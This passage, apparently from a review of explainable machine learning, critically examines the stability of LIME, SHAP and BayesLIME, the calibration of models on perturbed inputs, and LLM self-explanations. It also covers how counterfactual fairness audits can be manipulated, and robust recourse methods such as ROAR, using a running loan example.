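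Chugh and colleagues later measured something close to this. They repeatedly explained 50 inputs per dataset, with 500 queries each time, and compared the top five features between runs. A score of 1 means every run picked the same five features, and two runs that share four of the five score 0.67.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult income | Magic telescope | MNIST digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
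| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

BayesLIME with focused sampling was no more consistent than LIME on the four tabular datasets and slightly more consistent on images. EAGLE's designers ran this comparison and may have favoured their own method, but they had less reason to favour LIME over BayesLIME. The test measures consistency between runs, not the Lipschitz ratio, so it does not refute the 53 per cent figure, but it does make it doubtful that BayesLIME has a general advantage over LIME.

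The evidence from people is also thin. In a study with 31 students and researchers, the experimenters hid the parts of a digit that an explanation had marked as important and asked participants to name the digit, so more mistakes suggest a better explanation. Participants made errors 30.7 per cent of the time with BayesLIME and 25.7 per cent with LIME (p = 0.028). That was a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.056. The reported standard error of 0.003 doesn't fit the reported p-value, because a gap of five percentage points would then be almost 12 standard errors wide and p would be far smaller.

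The study also compared two ways of choosing an explanation. For each image, the researchers generated explanations using between 3 and about 3,000 perturbations, then chose the LIME explanation with the highest fidelity and the BayesLIME explanation with the highest P(ε = 0). A linear model with 20 features can fit three points almost perfectly, so if they measured fidelity on the same perturbations used to fit each explanation, choosing by fidelity may have favoured explanations built from very little data.

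### Which feature comes first?

An applicant usually sees a ranked list, and it is hard to judge a ranking from a separate interval for each feature. Suppose two importances are estimated at 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their 95 per cent intervals overlap, yet if the errors are independent there is a 99 per cent chance that the first true importance is larger. This probability can be calculated from BayesLIME's posterior, but as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Slack and colleagues did not test disagreement between rankings.

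Conti and colleagues test rankings directly. They estimate the distribution of each feature's scores from 50 runs, then measure the distance between two features' distributions, which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking counts as reliable down to position k if the features in the top k are at least 0.9 apart. For bell curves of equal width, this requires the averages to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. They acknowledge that an unfaithful method can still get a perfect score.

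On two of their four datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite in a German Credit example, where a model refused an applicant with high confidence but two runs of SHAP gave entirely different top three features. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

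The likely reason for the difference is the background sample, the set of people whose values SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Hwang and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 for each run, while Conti and colleagues appear to have kept theirs fixed. (Hwang and colleagues could not fully control SHAP's other random choices, so they do not blame the background for all of the variation.)

Changing the background sample can change the main reason given for our lender's refusal. Against an average applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £8,000, KernelSHAP gave −0.20 to income and −0.06 to debt. With a background sample that averaged £32,000 and £4,000, it would give −0.04 to income and −0.18 to debt. Both answers are exact. An interval computed from one background cannot account for this difference, because a new background changes the quantity being estimated.

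Run-to-run variation also matters when comparing two explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands and checked whether this changed the importance of age more than rerunning the explainer did. It did in all six versions of the test for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs, even with 5,000 perturbations. However, KernelSHAP evaluated the model far more times, using 1,500 combinations of features, each averaged over 40 background rows.

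### When the model misjudges the perturbations

More sampling also cannot help if the black box gives distorted outputs on perturbed inputs. A photograph with half its area blacked out is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) tested whether models stay calibrated on such inputs, meaning that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Calibration was often poor, and for most models it got worse as more features were removed.

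The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant fitted on ordinary inputs sometimes made calibration worse. For one image model, ViT, it raised the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which fits a different constant for each level of perturbation and cut that error to 0.008. ReCalX never changes which class the model ranks first.

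The explanations improved too. On an electricity dataset, retraining the model without the three features that the recalibrated explanations ranked highest raised its loss by 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent using the original ranking. LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of all four image models also became less sensitive to small changes in the input.

The theory is less informative than these experiments. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between an explanation and its perfectly calibrated version is at most 2CE + √(8 ln(1/δ)), where CE is the largest calibration error. At 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound gives no information about them at that confidence level.

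In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a model that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible. Their correction, MCal, fits a linear adjustment to the model's raw scores so that its predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. LIME and SHAP then ranked features more accurately on the brain scans. One risk is that the adjustment's training target stays "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour.

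Both corrections also change what the explanation describes, so someone debugging the model may still prefer an explanation of its original outputs.

### Language models that explain themselves

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) asked three OpenAI models to explain their answers to mathematical and commonsense questions and state how confident they were in each explanation. The stated confidence averaged 94.46 per cent and barely varied, so it could not separate good explanations from bad ones.

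Tanneru and colleagues also measured how well explanations agreed across ten paraphrases of a question or five sampled answers to it. Greater agreement generally went with greater faithfulness, but the comparison used averages from only five datasets. They also report that correct answers had more consistent explanations than wrong ones. In their appendix, this difference was statistically significant in only four of 20 comparisons, all four with InstructGPT.

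Later work supports their distrust of stated confidence. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that irrelevant wording could shift models' self-reports, and suggests that consistency across rephrased prompts may be a better signal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that explanations can vary even between identical runs, which makes faithfulness harder to test.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion: models' explanations help predict their behaviour, although the explanations never mentioned uncertainty. For the Qwen 3 models, inconsistent behaviour caused only 5 to 15 per cent of the unfaithfulness. Most of the unfaithful explanations came from models behaving consistently, so repeated runs would not have exposed them.

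## Why can counterfactual explanations mislead, and what makes them more robust?

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by searching for one, and the result can depend on where the search starts. The program minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), which balances reaching the required score y′ against staying close to the application x. Many programs start at x and keep moving in whichever direction lowers this total.

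Suppose the lender's score now depends only on the length of the loan. It is lowest, at 0.3, for a five-year loan, and rises by 0.075 for each year below five and by 0.15 for each year above. The lender still requires 0.6, so it approves loans of up to one year or at least seven. With a large λ, the total has one valley near one year and another near seven, with a hill at five. If an applicant asks for 4.9 years, the search starts just left of the hill and ends near one year, a change of about 3.9 years. If an applicant asks for 5.1 years, the search ends near seven, a change of about 1.9. Adding 2.1 years to reach seven would have been a smaller change for the first applicant, but the search never crosses the hill.

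### Passing a fairness audit

An auditor can test a model for discrimination by comparing how much people in each group must change, on average, to get a favorable decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner can defeat this test. They built models that required similar average changes from two groups, but much smaller changes from one group if someone slightly altered its members' records before the search for counterfactuals. In their illustration, changing a man's age by half a year is enough. An auditor who runs the search on the unaltered records would miss this disparity.

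They tested neural networks on German Credit, with women as the protected group, and on Communities and Crime, which describes US communities by 99 features. On the second dataset the model predicts violent crime, a low-risk prediction is the favourable result, and the protected group is communities with a Black majority. The four search methods were Wachter and colleagues' original, a sparse variant, a version that stays close to real favourable cases (prototypes), and DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals. These were the average costs on Communities and Crime:

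| Search method | Protected group | Other group | Other group, altered records | Cost reduction | Other group, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 19.11 |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3× | 27.33 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6× | 19.21 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5× | 11.90 |

The cost reductions compare altered with unaltered records on the same manipulated model, where the cost of recourse for unaltered records was higher than usual. Compared with an ordinary model, the favoured communities' recourse cost was about 11 times lower under Wachter's search, but only about 1.2 times lower under DiCE and the sparse variant. The costs are also a poor measure of real effort, because the search could change all 99 features, including demographic ones.

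The manipulation also did not fully hide the gap between the groups, which was still 6.99 with DiCE, compared with 24.41 for the ordinary model. The model built to fool the sparse search was less accurate, falling from 81.2 to 77.9 per cent.

On German Credit, the cost reductions were smaller, at 1.8 to 2.2 times, and it is less clear that the models looked fair. For the prototype search, the average costs are 10.51 and 13.98, which differ by 3.47, but the paper lists the gap as 0.06. For Wachter's search, the costs differ by 0.57, but the paper lists the gap as 0.75.

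The attack assumes the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is often realistic, because regulators tend to publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They leave open whether a model built to fool one search would fool another, so an auditor has good reason to try several.

Instability can also affect groups unequally even when no one is being dishonest. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Artelt and Hammer found minority groups' counterfactuals to be more sensitive to small input changes. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals meant to be comparable both between similar individuals and between groups. This may help applicants, but given the 2021 result, an auditor can't treat equal average recourse costs as proof that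 the model is fair.

### Making the search harder to fool

Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective defence on Communities and Crime. With Wachter's search, it lowered the cost reduction from 20.1 times to 1.2, compared with 4.3 when starting from a random point and 16.9 when starting from the average favourable case. But on German Credit, a random start worked better than noise for all three methods that Slack and colleagues tested with both.

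Accuracy fell to 75.3 per cent for a manipulated model built against the noisy search. Slack and colleagues describe this fall as a drawback of the defence, but an honest lender's predictions don't depend on where a search starts, so the noise need not make them less accurate.

Another drawback of noise is that the same applicant may get a different answer on each run. In the loan example, if the noise has a standard deviation of one year, 46 per cent of searches for the 4.9-year applicant start on the right of the hill, as do 54 per cent for the 5.1-year applicant. The average changes in loan length they need become 3.1 and 2.9 years, instead of 3.9 and 1.9. This narrows the gap between two similar applicants, but each applicant's answer now varies between runs. Running ten noisy searches and keeping the answer that needs the smallest change would fix both problems, since almost every batch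 would find the seven-year loan.

Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the manipulation, with little effect on accuracy, though it leaves applicants with fewer options. Using a smaller model helped too, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent when the model was a quarter of its original size.

The 2021 result does not cover methods that search without following a slope, such as MACE, which gives the problem to a logic solver, and FACE, which looks for a path through existing data points. Slack and colleagues measured the average distance of 1.76 from the communities' original records, so these nearby counterfactuals already existed and Wachter's search had missed them. An exact search for the nearest counterfactual, using the same distance measure, would have reported an average of 1.76 or less and exposed this particular manipulation.

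### When the lender changes the model

An exact search finds the best counterfactuals, but these often lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the model can invalidate them (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). For example, an applicant may follow the advice exactly, only for it to fail because the lender has retrained the model in the meantime. The kind of robustness discussed above concerns small changes to the input while the model stays fixed.

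The applicant whom the original lender refused could get the loan by raising their income to £45,000, which gives a score of exactly 0.6. If retraining lowers the weight on income from 0.02 to 0.019, the same applicant scores 0.555 at that income and is refused again.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed ROAR, which chooses the advice that does best under the worst model in a set Δ of possible changes:

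x″ = argmin over x′ of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_δ(x′), 1) + λc(x, x′) ]

Here ℓ measures how far the changed model f_δ is from approving x′, and c is the cost of recourse. ROAR alternates between finding the worst model for the current advice and adjusting the advice for that model. If each of our lender's weights could shift against the applicant by 0.001, the applicant would need an income of about £47,900 to be sure of approval.

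Upadhyay and colleagues tested the recommendations on models retrained after the data changed. For logistic regression, the table shows the share of recommendations that still worked, with the average cost in brackets. AR is an exact search for linear models.

| Change in the data | Wachter | AR | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, after corrections | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
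| Small-business loans, different years | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Students, different school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

AR's advice always took the least effort to follow, but between 47 and 84 per cent of it stopped working after the model changed. ROAR's advice failed far less often but took two to four times as much effort. For neural networks, ROAR first approximates the model with LIME, and on German Credit 22 per cent of its recommendations failed even on the original model.

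The paper also proves an upper limit on the extra cost, but the limit is too loose to be reassuring. One of its terms is D√(ln(1/η)/2), where D is the greatest distance between any two possible inputs and 1 − η is the confidence level. Above about 86 per cent confidence, this term alone exceeds D. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) shows that costs of that order do occur. It found that for a neural network, ROAR's average recommendation could be further from the person receiving it than the two most distant people in the dataset are from each other.

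Part of this cost comes from the search and not from robustness itself. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) shows how to compute the best possible recourse for logistic regression and similar models. It limits the sum of the absolute changes to the weights, so the worst-case change affects only one weight. That leaves two simple problems to solve per feature, one for an increase and one for a decrease. On two loan datasets, ROAR's combined penalty for cost and risk of refusal was 21 to 2,500 per cent higher than the optimum.

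Kyaw and colleagues also state their theorem for other measures of total change, including Euclidean length, but the argument fails there. Suppose two features both equal 1 and the weights can move by a total length of 1. Changing one weight lowers the score by 1, while changing both by about 0.71 lowers it by about 1.41, so the worst model doesn't change just one weight. This doesn't affect their comparison with ROAR, which uses the sum of absolute changes.

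Other recent methods look for advice that works on every model the lender might reasonably have chosen. *ElliCE* (2026) does this for an approximation of the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows the set to mix neural networks, decision trees and other types. Sometimes no such advice exists, because the applicant can't make the required change or because no application would be approved by every model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose how many models must agree, and requiring more agreement moves the advice further from the applicant's current profile.

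*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses uncertainty about how features affect each other, rather than uncertainty about the model. If the data can't show which of two linked features causes the other, and the applicant can change only one of them, fully robust recourse may be impossible.

A claim that recourse is robust should therefore specify which model changes it covers. When *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones under the same model changes, the methods' rankings changed. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) questions whether applicants should bear the burden of robustness. It finds that robust recourse tends to push everyone towards majority behaviour and can worsen existing disparities. It proposes that developers choose updated models that keep more of the old advice valid. This seems fairer, since the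 lender decides when to retrain.

### Why useful advice cannot always be stable

Better algorithms can't always prevent explanations from jumping when the input changes slightly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and change continuously with the input. A Lipschitz guarantee is stricter than continuity, so no method that provides recourse can meet it for these models either.

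The theorem assumes that a person can move at most a distance δ, and that their success depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move. Success must be possible for some pair of outputs but not automatic, and there must be a line of allowed changes longer than δ. An attribution of any size provides recourse if, whenever a reachable input gives the person what they want, it points towards such an input. Counterfactuals count as attributions here because the change x′ − x gives a number for each feature.

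The loan example shows why the conflict arises. Suppose applicants can change the length of their loan by up to 4.5 years, and the advice is a negative number for a shorter loan and a positive number for a longer one. An applicant asking for two years can reach only the one-year loan, so the advice must be negative. An applicant asking for six can reach only the seven-year loan, so it must be positive. If the advice changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between 2.5 and 5.5 years. An applicant at that point would be told to change nothing, even though they could get a loan by choosing either a shorter or a longer one.

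SmoothGrad illustrates one side of this conflict. With noise of one year, its output is zero at about 4.6 years, so it doesn't tell that applicant which direction to move, although it keeps its Lipschitz guarantee. Fokkema and colleagues found similar failures with an automated check of profile pictures, which scores the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, a darker background would have helped, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that gave no usable advice.

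*The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that slopes can also mislead about how far to move. Suppose two applicants are both 1 point below the threshold, and their scores both start rising by 1 point per unit of change. If the first score curves upwards and the second downwards, with second derivatives of 0.4 and −0.4, the first applicant needs to move 0.85 units and the second 1.38. A rule based only on the score and the slope has to recommend the same distance to both, so either the second applicant is still refused or the first moves at least 0.53 units too far. Checking the model's score at several points along the way avoids this.

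Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority over stability. That seems right for the direction of the advice, but the distance to the nearest approved input can still be stable. On the loan model, an exact search switches from advising a one-year loan to advising a seven-year loan at four years, but the distance doesn't jump because both are three years away. In general, two applicants' distances to their nearest approved inputs never differ by more than the distance between the applicants. The jump from 3.9 to 1.9 years at the start of this section was therefore a fault of the search, and an auditor can reasonably object to it.

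Not every model has this conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual changes continuously with the input if the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. The original lender's linear formula satisfies this condition. *ElliCE* uses the same fact for linear models. The inputs that all its candidate models approve form a convex region, so small changes in the applicant's details change its advice only slightly. Neural networks and decision trees usually lack this guarantee.

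For those models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options. The applicants at 4.9 and 5.1 years would both hear that they could ask for one year or seven, and neither would lose an option because of a small difference in their applications. However, the search still has to find the options. DiCE produced four counterfactuals for each community and Slack and colleagues kept the closest, but DiCE still missed ones that required much smaller changes.
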